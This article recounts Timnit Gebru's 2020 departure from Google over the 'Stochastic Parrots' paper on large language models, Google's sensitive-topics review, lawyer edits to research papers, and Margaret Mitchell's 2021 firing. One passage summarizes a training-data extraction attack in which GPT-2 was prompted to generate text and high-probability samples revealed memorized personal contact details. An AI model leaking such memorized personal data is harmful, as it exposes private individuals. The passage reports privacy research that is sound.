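# Timnit Gebru's 2020 exit from Google and corporate control over critical AI research

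## Google's Ethical AI team and the paper it helped write, 2016 to October 2020

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social harms of artificial intelligence. She co-led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division from September 2018. In December 2020, Google ended her employment after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper she had written with members of her team and two researchers at the University of Washington. The paper examines the risks of large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, such as Google's BERT or OpenAI's GPT-3. A Google executive had ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says she was fired. Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, and the two exits drew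 public attention to an argument about whether researchers can publish criticism of the companies that pay them.

### Why companies publish, and what they check first

In 2020 Google was the world's largest contributor to AI research conferences, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). Companies have practical reasons to publish this work. University-trained researchers make their names through papers, so a laboratory that forbade them to publish would struggle to hire. Other people also improve on published ideas, but rivals can use them too. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the design underneath BERT, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 on it, according to MIT Technology Review's December 2020 article *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*.

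Publication review, the internal approval that an employee needs before submitting a paper, exists to keep that price down. Eight current and former employees told Dave and Dastin, reporters at Reuters, that Google's standard review looked for pitfalls such as disclosed trade secrets. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Judging the science was a matter for peer review, in which a conference or journal asks outside experts to assess a paper. (In 2020 Google added a further check, the sensitive topics review, for papers on listed subjects.)

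Research on the harms of AI fits poorly into this arrangement, because the findings a company least wants published may contain no secrets. In chemicals or mining, independent experts distrust toxicity research that the industry has paid for. Simonite (2021), in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, points out that AI had no such separation and that company researchers were central to the study of its harms, since jobs elsewhere were scarcer and paid much less, and few universities could match the companies' data and computing power.

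### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell came to Google in 2016 from Microsoft, where she had noticed that an image-captioning system she was training called a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". In late 2017 she formed a small team at Google to work on such problems, and she soon asked Gebru to join. Gebru had designed audio circuits at Apple and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford before moving to a Microsoft research group. Several women who had worked at Google Brain, the laboratory that housed Mitchell's team, warned Gebru that it was hostile to women and people of color. She accepted when Mitchell offered to lead the team with her. The team grew to about a dozen people, including sociologists and anthropologists.

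Both women reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Google Brain researcher whom they came to see as an ally. Jeff Dean, the head of research and one of Google Brain's founders, ranked above Bengio. Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, gave Gebru the order about the paper in November 2020.

The team's best-known tool, the model card, drew on Gebru's experience at Apple, where she had worked from standard data sheets listing the properties of every component. Machine learning had no equivalent, so at Microsoft she and her collaborators proposed similar sheets for datasets. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which Gebru co-wrote with eight others, extended the idea to trained models. A model card is a one- or two-page record in which developers state who built a model, which uses it does and does not suit, and how it performed in tests. They should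 break the results down by group, and by combinations such as age and race, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups. Mindful of companies' concerns, Mitchell and her colleagues wrote that a card should not oblige anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Google's cloud division adopted the cards to report publicly how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images, and OpenAI later published one for GPT-3.

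The team also had quieter successes. Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member spoke privately with an engineer on the product, and after more conversations Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. The team helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to recognizing public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for nearly any purpose.

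Much of this depended on persuasion, which often failed. Product teams rarely had engineers to spare for safeguards, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. Publication had been difficult from the start. Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning was delayed for months in 2016 while managers debated whether the company should publicly discuss discrimination by software. Mitchell's first Google paper was about smile detectors that work equally well across races and genders. She had chosen smiles partly for their pleasant associations, but still went through rounds of meetings with lawyers. Google was therefore weighing more than trade secrets in research on race and gender years before the 2020 dispute.

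Gebru and Mitchell also clashed with Google over how it treated its staff, according to Simonite's account, which relies largely on their recollections. Mitchell told Dean that unfair performance reviews had held back her promotion. Gebru complained that a man with less experience had joined at a more senior level; Google then promoted her, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors. In 2019 the two women and two others circulated a document on the treatment of women in Google's research teams. After Gebru and another woman warned Dean about a researcher previously accused of sexual harassment, the researcher's lawyers accused them of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised the women to hire their own. One Google researcher called Gebru's behavior "very far outside the norm" and described colleagues who avoided certain technical topics for fear of an argument about race or gender. Gebru does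 not deny that a dispute on a mailing list in the summer of 2020 became heated, but says that it forced attention to real problems. Her managers thus knew her as a critic of the company's conduct as well as its technology, so it is hard to separate the effect of the paper from that of these other disputes.

### *Gender Shades* at Microsoft

Gebru had criticized an employer's product before, with a very different result. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that predict a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so the two researchers assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. Microsoft's program was right for 93.7% of the faces overall,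 but its error rate was 0.0% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%.

Gebru worked at Microsoft when the paper came out, and she had given her bosses little warning that it covered the company. A product manager asked her some questions. Her laboratory then promoted a New York Times article about the study on its homepage, under a photograph of Gebru. IBM announced an improved service with a nearly tenfold gain in accuracy on darker-skinned women, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study reveals racial bias in facial recognition software*. Microsoft said it had already taken steps of its own.

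The Microsoft and Google cases differ in more than their managers' temperaments. Microsoft was known for keeping its research division relatively isolated from the business. It also had not paid for the audit, since the tests took place in April and May 2017, before Gebru joined the company that summer. A flawed product could be fixed with better training photographs and a new release, but in the paper she began in 2020, Gebru and her coauthors questioned a whole way of building products.

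### *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*

Google had also just brought language models into its main business. In October 2019 Dean and two search executives told journalists that BERT had made the search engine better at interpreting long queries. Asked whether the advertising team used it too, one of the executives replied, "I'm sure they must be applying it." A Google employee with experience of publication review told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and ads.

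In September 2020, some 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two other teams working on responsible AI attended, but Gebru's team was not invited. That month she wrote to Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and asked whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of the Ethical AI team. Gebru told Google's communications department about the project, and when she told Dean about the draft in October, he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The group submitted the paper to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

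The seven authors reviewed existing research and ran no new experiments. Their draft listed 128 references. In ENN's *Large computer language models carry environmental social risks*, Bender later called the paper the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks. Mitchell expected readers to find it boring. FAccT published a revised version in March 2021, which covered the same main risks that MIT Technology Review had found in the draft.

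Bender and colleagues begin with the energy and money that language models require, taking their figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others. Training one translation model with neural architecture search, a method in which a program tries out many possible designs, emitted an estimated 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. Training BERT once took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. By the figures in MIT Technology Review, the search emitted more than 400 times as much as BERT, so the 284-ton estimate reflects an unusual procedure and is a poor guide to the emissions of an ordinary language model in 2019. Bender and colleagues also report that a gain of 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, could cost $150,000 in computing, and they conclude that such prices shut poorer institutions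 out of the research. They ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, a country likely to be under water by 2100, should bear the climate effects of English models when nobody builds comparable ones for their own language, Dhivehi.

The next argument is that a huge collection of text is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to pick out web pages resembling GPT-2's training text, so Reddit users' preferences shaped that larger collection too. The builders of another widely used web collection removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly about sex, and probably lost much writing by and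 for LGBTQ people.

The Reddit figures are indirect evidence because they describe the people who post links, not those who wrote the linked pages. But Bender and colleagues also cite tests of the models themselves. In one, researchers found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. In another, models like GPT-3 produced toxic sentences from harmless prompts. Bender and colleagues also worry about "value-lock", in which a model keeps the attitudes of the time its training text was collected because retraining costs too much for developers to keep up with social change.

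Nobody can easily check for such problems in a collection too large to describe. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for what happens when a team gathers more text than it can document and can never catch up. Without documentation, outsiders cannot study what went into a model or hold anyone responsible for the results. The paper proposes that teams budget for documentation at the outset and collect only as much text as that budget covers. This rule turns the thinking behind Model Cards into a limit on what teams can build. Applied strictly, it would probably have prevented GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 570 gigabytes of text.

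"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, while a model's training text contains only the forms. The paper concludes that a model that scores well on a comprehension test has exploited cues in the wording, and that researchers who chase such scores neglect more promising work. It says readers miss the model's reliance on form because people habitually look for an intention behind any fluent sentence. The paper calls the model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to learned probabilities, with no reference to meaning.

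"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns mostly of harms from convincing text that nobody is accountable for. Extremists could use generated text to fill recruitment forums with invented sympathizers. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper also warns of a risk to privacy, because larger models proved more susceptible to attacks that extract personal information from their training text.

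"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes comparatively mild recommendations. It says researchers should weigh environmental and financial costs before they start, choose their data with care, consult the people a system might hurt, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The paper does not call for a ban. It acknowledges that advances in language models have improved speech recognition, including automatic captions for deaf people, and suggests watermarking synthetic text as one way to keep such benefits while limiting abuse. But it urges the field to put its effort into something other than ever larger models, at a time when Google researchers were working on successors to BERT and GPT-3.

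Six years later, the argument about documentation has held up best. *MetaGAI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for automatic model card generation, cites a 2024 analysis of a large number of cards that found the evaluation and limitations sections were often missing or incomplete. Language models also still produce fluent but false statements. The claim that these systems can only manipulate form has held up much less well. After training models to predict text, developers now train them to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers, and the resulting models solve research-level mathematics problems and write coherent proofs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found plans for words that the model had not yet produced. Whether this amounts to understanding is still disputed, but "haphazardly"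 is the wrong word for it, and the suspicion that larger models were leading research astray is now much weaker. The energy figures are now useful only as a record of how much energy training used in 2019.

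## The dispute over the paper and Gebru's exit, October to December 2020

### From approval to an order to withdraw

Gebru submitted the paper for publication review on October 7, 2020, and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. The authors sent it to FAccT but did not consider it finished. Gebru had asked for comments from about 30 researchers who built large language models, studied bias in them, used them, or were likely to disagree with the paper, and she planned to revise the draft based on their answers. She was also waiting to hear from Google's public relations and policy staff, who by her account did nothing in two months except ask her for updates.

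On the afternoon of Thursday, November 19, a meeting with Kacholia appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it was due to start. By Gebru's account, Kacholia told her that product leaders and others inside the company had found the paper unacceptable, and gave her until November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw it or take the Google authors' names off. Gebru recalls asking who had objected and whether she could change the passages they disliked, and getting only vague answers. She later complained to colleagues that the deadline had nothing to do with the conference's timetable.

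Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. Nobody told Gebru who had written it, and Simonite had to reconstruct its contents from Gebru's memory and her notes from the time. According to these, the unnamed critics complained that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture of the technology. They also claimed that Google had "engineered" all its own uses of large language models to avoid these pitfalls. They suggested no specific edits.

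Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", in which she asked how she might revise the paper. She sent it to Kacholia on Friday, writing in the covering email that she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders". In a December 14 interview with MIT Technology Review, Gebru recalled that Kacholia responded on Monday by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names, and did not address anything in her reply. Google declined to comment on the interview.

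### The emails of December 1 to 3

On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review for future research. Otherwise she would leave the company after having time to make sure her team could cope. Data Center Dynamics noted that this email had not become public, so its terms are known only from the two sides' accounts.

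Gebru sent the second email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list, and Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She was answering colleagues who were drafting a document about the low number of women in Google's research division. She wrote that only about 14% of that year's hires were women, while 39% of Bengio's hires were women and he had gained nothing by it. She advised her colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She recounted the dispute over the paper without naming it and called it "silencing marginalized voices". She suggested that they consider pressure from outside the company, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had first made technology companies report their diversity figures.

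The next evening, while Gebru was in Austin on a road trip, a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned, as Kacholia had told the team. Gebru found an email in her personal inbox in which Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". Kacholia cited Gebru's message to the mailing list as the reason, calling parts of it "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's company account, and Gebru announced on Twitter that she had been fired.

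Dean gave Google's version to the research staff on Thursday, December 3. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He said a "cross functional team" then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored relevant research. According to Dean, Gebru responded with conditions, including that Google name everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and Google accepted "her decision to resign". He also asked staff to disregard what he described as her call to stop work on diversity programs. This somewhat overstated her message, which told people to stop writing documents and press for accountability from their leaders instead. But she did tell them that the existing programs were useless, and she was a manager writing to hundreds of employees.

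### Resigned or fired

The two sides describe Gebru's offer in much the same way. In tweets quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she wrote that if Google could not meet her conditions, "then I can work on a last date". Dean said she would "leave Google and work on an end date". Google's use of the word "resign" therefore has some support, since she had told the company she would leave if it refused her conditions, and it did refuse.

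But she had not yet left or set a leaving date. In another tweet, quoted in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*, she said she had promised to respond after her vacation. Someone who offers to work out a leaving date expects to discuss it, and Google did not discuss it with her. Kacholia's email also reads more like a dismissal than an acceptance, because Kacholia cited Gebru's conduct as the reason for ending her employment at once. Bengio, Gebru's direct manager, knew of no resignation, according to Vice. Gebru told NPR that people on her team said Google had "resignated" her, a word they had coined. A plainer description is that she threatened to resign and Google fired her before she could.

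Vice also reported that California law was on Gebru's side, because it treats a worker as fired if she announces a leaving date and the employer then dismisses her immediately. The article named no statute, and Gebru had not set a date. The nearest rule concerns unemployment benefits. California officials ask which side was the "moving party" in ending the job, and they generally count it as a discharge if the employer sends someone away before a notice period ends without paying for the rest of it. Gebru would have had a good argument under that test, though neither Kacholia's published words nor Dean's email mentions pay. But the rule has little bearing on whether Google was entitled to end her employment. California employers can generally dismiss staff at any time unless the reason is illegal, such as race discrimination or retaliation for protected complaints, so Google's reasons mattered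 more legally than whether it called the exit a resignation.

### The two-week rule

Dean was right that the paper did not get a two-week review, since it was approved a day after submission. Google had some reason to want that review for a paper with five of its employees among the seven authors. But Dean also wrote that the paper "was approved for submission and submitted" without waiting for the reviewers' comments, and he did not say who had approved it. Whoever did had the authority to let the paper go out. Google waited six weeks after that approval before ordering the authors to withdraw it.

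Gebru's team answered him on Monday, December 7, in a letter published by Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group that grew out of a 2018 protest over sexual harassment. The team had collected data on the timing of Google's internal reviews and approvals. Most came right before the deadline, and 41% came after it. These figures came from people who wanted to vindicate her, and Vice's summary of the letter does not give the number of papers or the period covered. Google did not respond to Vice's request for comment. Even if the true share of late approvals was half as large, Google's researchers routinely broke the two-week rule with their managers' consent.

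Nicolas Le Roux, the Montreal researcher who had said that reviewers never judged his literature reviews, wrote on Twitter that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then choose when to enforce them and against whom. Nobody has published the records needed to test this, such as how Google treated late papers by different authors or on different subjects. Other Google researchers told Simonite that papers on AI quite often worried managers before release, but that authors could usually work through the objections. Gebru had asked to do that in her six pages. A late submission might explain why nobody raised the objections in October, but it does not explain why Google refused to discuss them in November.

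### The missing research

Dean said the paper described the environmental cost of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies", and that it raised bias without taking account of recent work on reducing it. In a version he later made public, he added that listing risks without showing researchers how to mitigate them "misses the mark". The gaps had kept Google from "being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it", as quoted in SBS News' *Google researcher Timnit Gebru wrote a staff email about ‘marginalised voices’*.

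This concern for affiliation helps explain the odd choice Kacholia had offered. If the paper appeared without its Google authors' names, the public could still read it, but the company would not be vouching for it. The five employees would lose credit for their work, and readers would not know that people inside Google shared these worries.

The draft could have omitted important work despite its 128 references, so how it used them is better evidence. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias, but argued that these had not gone far enough. Dean was therefore wrong if he meant that the authors had ignored such research. He may have been right that they missed particular papers, and Bender said she was "very open" to adding more. Any missing papers on bias could hardly have changed the conclusion. Oren Etzioni,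 who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory whose work the draft cited, told WIRED that removing bias from language models was "still work in progress".

Outside readers thought the draft was competent but not brilliant. Julien Cornebise of University College London called it "very solid and well-researched", while an academic who spoke to Simonite placed it in the "middle of the road". Dean had written that Google's review aimed to match the rigor of peer-reviewed journals. FAccT accepted the paper after peer review, as Tech Brew (2021) reported in February. The acceptance does not prove that every citation was in place, but it makes it unlikely that the faults were too serious to fix in a revision. Simonite reports that many AI researchers found Dean's complaint baffling because authors normally deal with a missing reference by adding it.

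FAccT published the paper without the names of three of the Google authors. Bender credited the three, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, in the slides of a 2022 talk.

### The 284-ton estimate

Dean had a better argument about energy than the one in his email. The paper took its 284-ton estimate from the 2019 study by Strubell and her colleagues. The estimate was for a search Google researchers had run to design a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. Strubell's group had no access to Google's records, so they worked from the published description and assumed ordinary graphics chips in an average American data center. They also assumed the search had tested its candidate designs on the full-sized model.

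In April 2021, David Patterson, Dean and seven colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, published a recalculation in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They reported that the search had tested its candidates on a much smaller stand-in for the full task, which made the 2019 energy estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organization. Google had also used more efficient chips in an efficient data center with cleaner electricity than average, which cut emissions by a further factor of nearly five. Their corrected figure was 3.2 tons, so the estimate in Gebru's paper was about 88 times too high. MIT Technology Review had told its readers in December to treat Strubell's numbers as minimums.

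An error this large in a striking number is a real fault, and a company could reasonably refuse to put its name to a false figure about its own system. But Gebru was repeating Strubell's mistake, which outsiders could easily make. The correction appeared in print four months after Gebru left and depended partly on information about Google's own machines. If anyone at Google knew in November 2020 that the figure was wrong, the natural course was to tell the five authors who worked there. The correction does not appear in Dean's email or in any known account of the document that Bengio read. Dean complained that the paper overlooked later gains in efficiency, not that the original number was wrong.

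The correction would also have left most of the paper intact. Patterson and his colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tons, nearly twice the 284-ton figure they had refuted, so the authors were right to worry about the energy used by very large models. Their arguments about training data and misleading text did not depend on carbon. Replacing the estimate would have taken a sentence or two, and there was time to do it before the conference in March. Google could have justified insisting on the change, but not on withdrawing the paper. By cutting off discussion with the authors, it also gave up its best chance of getting the number fixed, and the 284-ton estimate went into the published version.

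### Google's motive

Google's decisions to order the paper withdrawn and to end Gebru's employment immediately may have had different causes.

Many outsiders attributed the order to money. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, pointed out that Google had designed BERT to run best on its own chips, which customers could only rent through its cloud service. Any company that trained a large model was also likely to rent a lot of computing power. One forecast, made before BERT existed, put the market for language software at $22.3 billion a year by 2025. Search, which BERT now helped to run, had brought Google $26.3 billion in a single quarter. If Gebru's notes are accurate, the criticisms that Bengio read aloud also fit this explanation, because they concern the reputation of the technology and of Google's products more than the scholarship.

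But the paper contained little that was new or aimed at Google. OpenAI had discussed bias and energy use at some length in the paper that introduced GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was its only commercial product at the time, and a leading AI conference gave that paper an award. Google's own researchers wrote the study of BERT and disability that Gebru's paper cited, and WIRED reported that all of them still appeared to work there. If Google had only wanted to hide the flaws of language models, it would have stopped that study too. Gebru and her coauthors went further by asking whether the field should keep building larger models at all, which product leaders may have found harder to accept than a list of defects. Simonite also heard a less principled explanation, that other responsible AI teams with closer ties to Google's products may have felt Gebru's group was intruding on their work.

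The paper does less to explain why Google removed Gebru so quickly. Google told Simonite that managers had been reluctant to explain their objections partly because they feared she would spread them around the company. Her message to the mailing list probably confirmed that fear, and it is the only misconduct alleged in the quoted parts of Kacholia's email. Gebru did not think "the end result was just about this paper", and she blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. Ifeoma Ozoma, a friend of hers who had also worked at Google, told NPR that the company would not have let a white man go for similar behavior. Ozoma saw a wider pattern in how Google treated employees who agitated for change. On the day Gebru lost her job, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organize, accused Google of illegally firing two employees involved in labor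 organizing. The timing was a coincidence, but the accusation shows that others also said Google punished dissent.

Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had "ultimately made" the decision about the paper, but it remains unclear who first objected to it and who wrote the document that Bengio read. Gebru said she could not imagine Dean starting the affair, though he had approved the outcome. Six months later, Simonite still could not establish who had wanted the paper stopped, or why Google had expelled a well-known critic at once when the public reaction was easy to foresee.

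## The sensitive topics review, Mitchell's firing and Google's changes, 2020 to 2021

Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters reported that Google had begun tightening control over its researchers' papers months before the dispute with her. Dave and Dastin's December 23 report, which also ran in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with researchers. It described the sensitive topics review and at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

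### How the review worked

Three current employees told Reuters that the review began in June 2020. It was added to the standard publication review. The new policy asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on a listed subject. An objection at that stage could end a study without anyone outside the company hearing about it, so a count of altered papers would understate the policy's effect.

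The list had dozens of entries. Some were techniques, such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Others were countries (China, Iran and Israel), industries (oil, insurance and telecoms) or broad subjects such as religion, location data and COVID-19. The list also included home security, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend web content, all areas where Google or its sister companies had products. Another entry was the study of bias in Google's own services, which was close to the center of the Ethical AI team's work.

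Google explained on one internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". This is partly reasonable. A program that guesses people's politics could do real damage, and a lawyer may know more about privacy rules than a computer scientist. But public relations staff have no special knowledge of ethics, and the requests Reuters uncovered were mostly about Google's image and legal exposure.

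Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this review. Google approved the paper in a day, which left little time to consult three departments, but Gebru was waiting for comments from public relations and policy staff, two of the groups the policy named. The "cross functional team" that Dean said had rejected the paper may have been part of this review or separate from it.

### Changes to three papers

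In the summer of 2020, a senior manager reviewed a paper on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show each user. Shortly before publication, the manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from "the real challenges". The draft had mentioned YouTube, but one researcher later told the reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". The draft had also raised concerns that recommender systems could promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and lead to "political polarization". According to Reuters, the published paper instead said that they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

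At least in its July 2021 version, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) is less of an advertisement than this contrast suggests. It presents accuracy, fairness and diversity as goals that earlier researchers had proposed, alongside reducing addiction and polarization. It also criticizes companies for dealing with harms one at a time, often after they have spread. But its examples come from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and others, and it never mentions YouTube, so readers could learn nothing from it about the faults of Google's own recommender systems.

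The 2020 version had also left out the names of the Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why. The July 2021 version restored two names, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, with a footnote saying that earlier versions had withheld them "by determination of their employer". The employer was almost certainly Google, though the footnote does not name it. If so, Google had taken its researchers' names off one paper months before Kacholia told Gebru to remove them from another. Her order therefore looks more like something managers already did with papers they disliked than a punishment invented for Gebru.

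In the second, milder case, a source told Reuters that company reviewers had asked for a softer reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a December paper on understanding a foreign language. The published version said that the researchers had used Google Translate, and a separate sentence said that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations". Reuters did not name the paper, but it was probably *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), which presents a collection of Persian-language tests by researchers from Google and many other institutions. They translated some English test questions with Google Translate and had Persian speakers correct the results. A July 2021 revision contains nearly the same phrase about fixing inaccurate translations and reports that the annotators had corrected about two-thirds of the translated texts.

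Google's lawyers changed the third paper much more. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that a language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word. They had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized, mostly because GPT-2 assigned them a much higher probability than another model did. More than 600 were exact copies of training text. One contained a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address.

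A Google employee described the review of this paper as a "long-haul" with more than 100 email exchanges between researchers and reviewers. A draft explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but the researchers removed this after the company's reviews. On February 8, 2021, Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's Google co-authors, sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words that called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". When a lawyer makes academics sound nicer about something they find worrying, he wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". Reuters obtained the email, and BusinessLIVE published the Reuters account as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*. By Carlini's account, the lawyers required the researchers to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They also required them to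 delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and the finding that the models leaked copyrighted text.

Google replied that it had no objection to the topic, but that the paper had needed a thorough edit because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. This is a fair reason to remove "breach", which has a legal meaning, but a poor one for replacing "concerns". It also doesn't justify deleting the finding about copyrighted text, because whether a model has copied a page of a novel is a question of fact, even if lawyers disagree about whether the copying is legal.

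The wording of later versions fits Carlini's complaint. In the abstract quoted in Schneier's *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (January 2021), the sentence reporting that larger models are more vulnerable began with "For example". In a June 2021 revision, it began with "Worryingly". The revision also names Gmail's autocomplete as a model trained on private messages, where a leak would breach users' confidentiality. The two versions do not show who chose the original words, but "worrying" was one of the terms that Carlini said lawyers objected to.

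The legal risks became public despite the lawyers, because most of the paper's authors worked outside Google. Four of them discussed the risks in a blog post, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), which was circulating by early January. They wrote that memorized personal data might violate the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. They also printed about a page of a Harry Potter novel that GPT-3 had reproduced, and argued that such copying weakened a defense of AI training that OpenAI had made to American officials. Researchers who worked only with Google colleagues would have had nobody outside the company to raise these risks for them. Gebru's paper also had outside coauthors, Bender and her student, whom Google could not order to withdraw it.

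Google declined to comment on the December report, but it could reasonably have argued that it was not trying to suppress all research on the harms of AI. Dean had said earlier that month that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects. Google also promoted the extraction paper in Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* and acknowledged that the results applied to large language models generally.

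However, a count of published papers does not show whether they were edited before publication. All three of the edited papers were published, so a total like Dean's could include them. Reuters learned of the cases from insiders and did not take a sample, so nobody can estimate from its report how common such edits were. Mitchell and three other staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. Mitchell said that blocking appropriate research for reasons out of line with "high-quality peer review" would amount to censorship. By her standard, the changes to the extraction paper were harder to defend than a demand to correct a wrong number.

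### The reaction

*Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021) reports that close to 6,000 people, including some 2,700 Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru by January 20, 2021. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told all staff in early December that the company would investigate what had happened. He acknowledged that it still had progress to make on racial and gender equity.

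The Ethical AI team sent Pichai its demands on December 16. It wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job and commit publicly to academic integrity, and it wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologize. The researchers wrote that their work "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" (Fortune, 2020). The same day, nine Democratic members of Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Yvette Clarke, wrote to ask Pichai about the company's plans to review Gebru's firing and its policies on publishing research.

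Google also lost staff and standing over the dispute. David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over the treatment of Gebru. Simonite reported that Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who studies AI's effects on society, refused $60,000 in Google funding in protest. A little over a week after Google fired Mitchell, FAccT, the conference that had accepted the disputed paper, suspended Google as a sponsor of its 2021 meeting. Michael Ekstrand, who helped manage sponsorships, told VentureBeat that the conference's executive committee had made the decision.

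In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups working to broaden participation in the field, ended their own sponsorship deals with Google and urged it to allow research critical of its products. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI. None of this threatened Google's revenue, but the company relied on academics' goodwill to recruit researchers. Dean admitted to an interviewer that month that Google had taken a "reputational hit".

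### Mitchell's firing

Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen the case that Google could police itself. After Gebru's exit, she publicly criticized Google and, in an email quoted by VentureBeat, called the firing "a really, really, really terrible decision". According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she also wrote a script to collect notes from her work email account about incidents she considered discriminatory.

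Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021. It said its systems had detected an account copying thousands of files out of the company and sharing them with several outside accounts. The Alphabet Workers Union, which she had joined, said it was concerned that this was retaliation. After a five-week investigation, Google fired her on February 19. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Google whacked*, the company accused her of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

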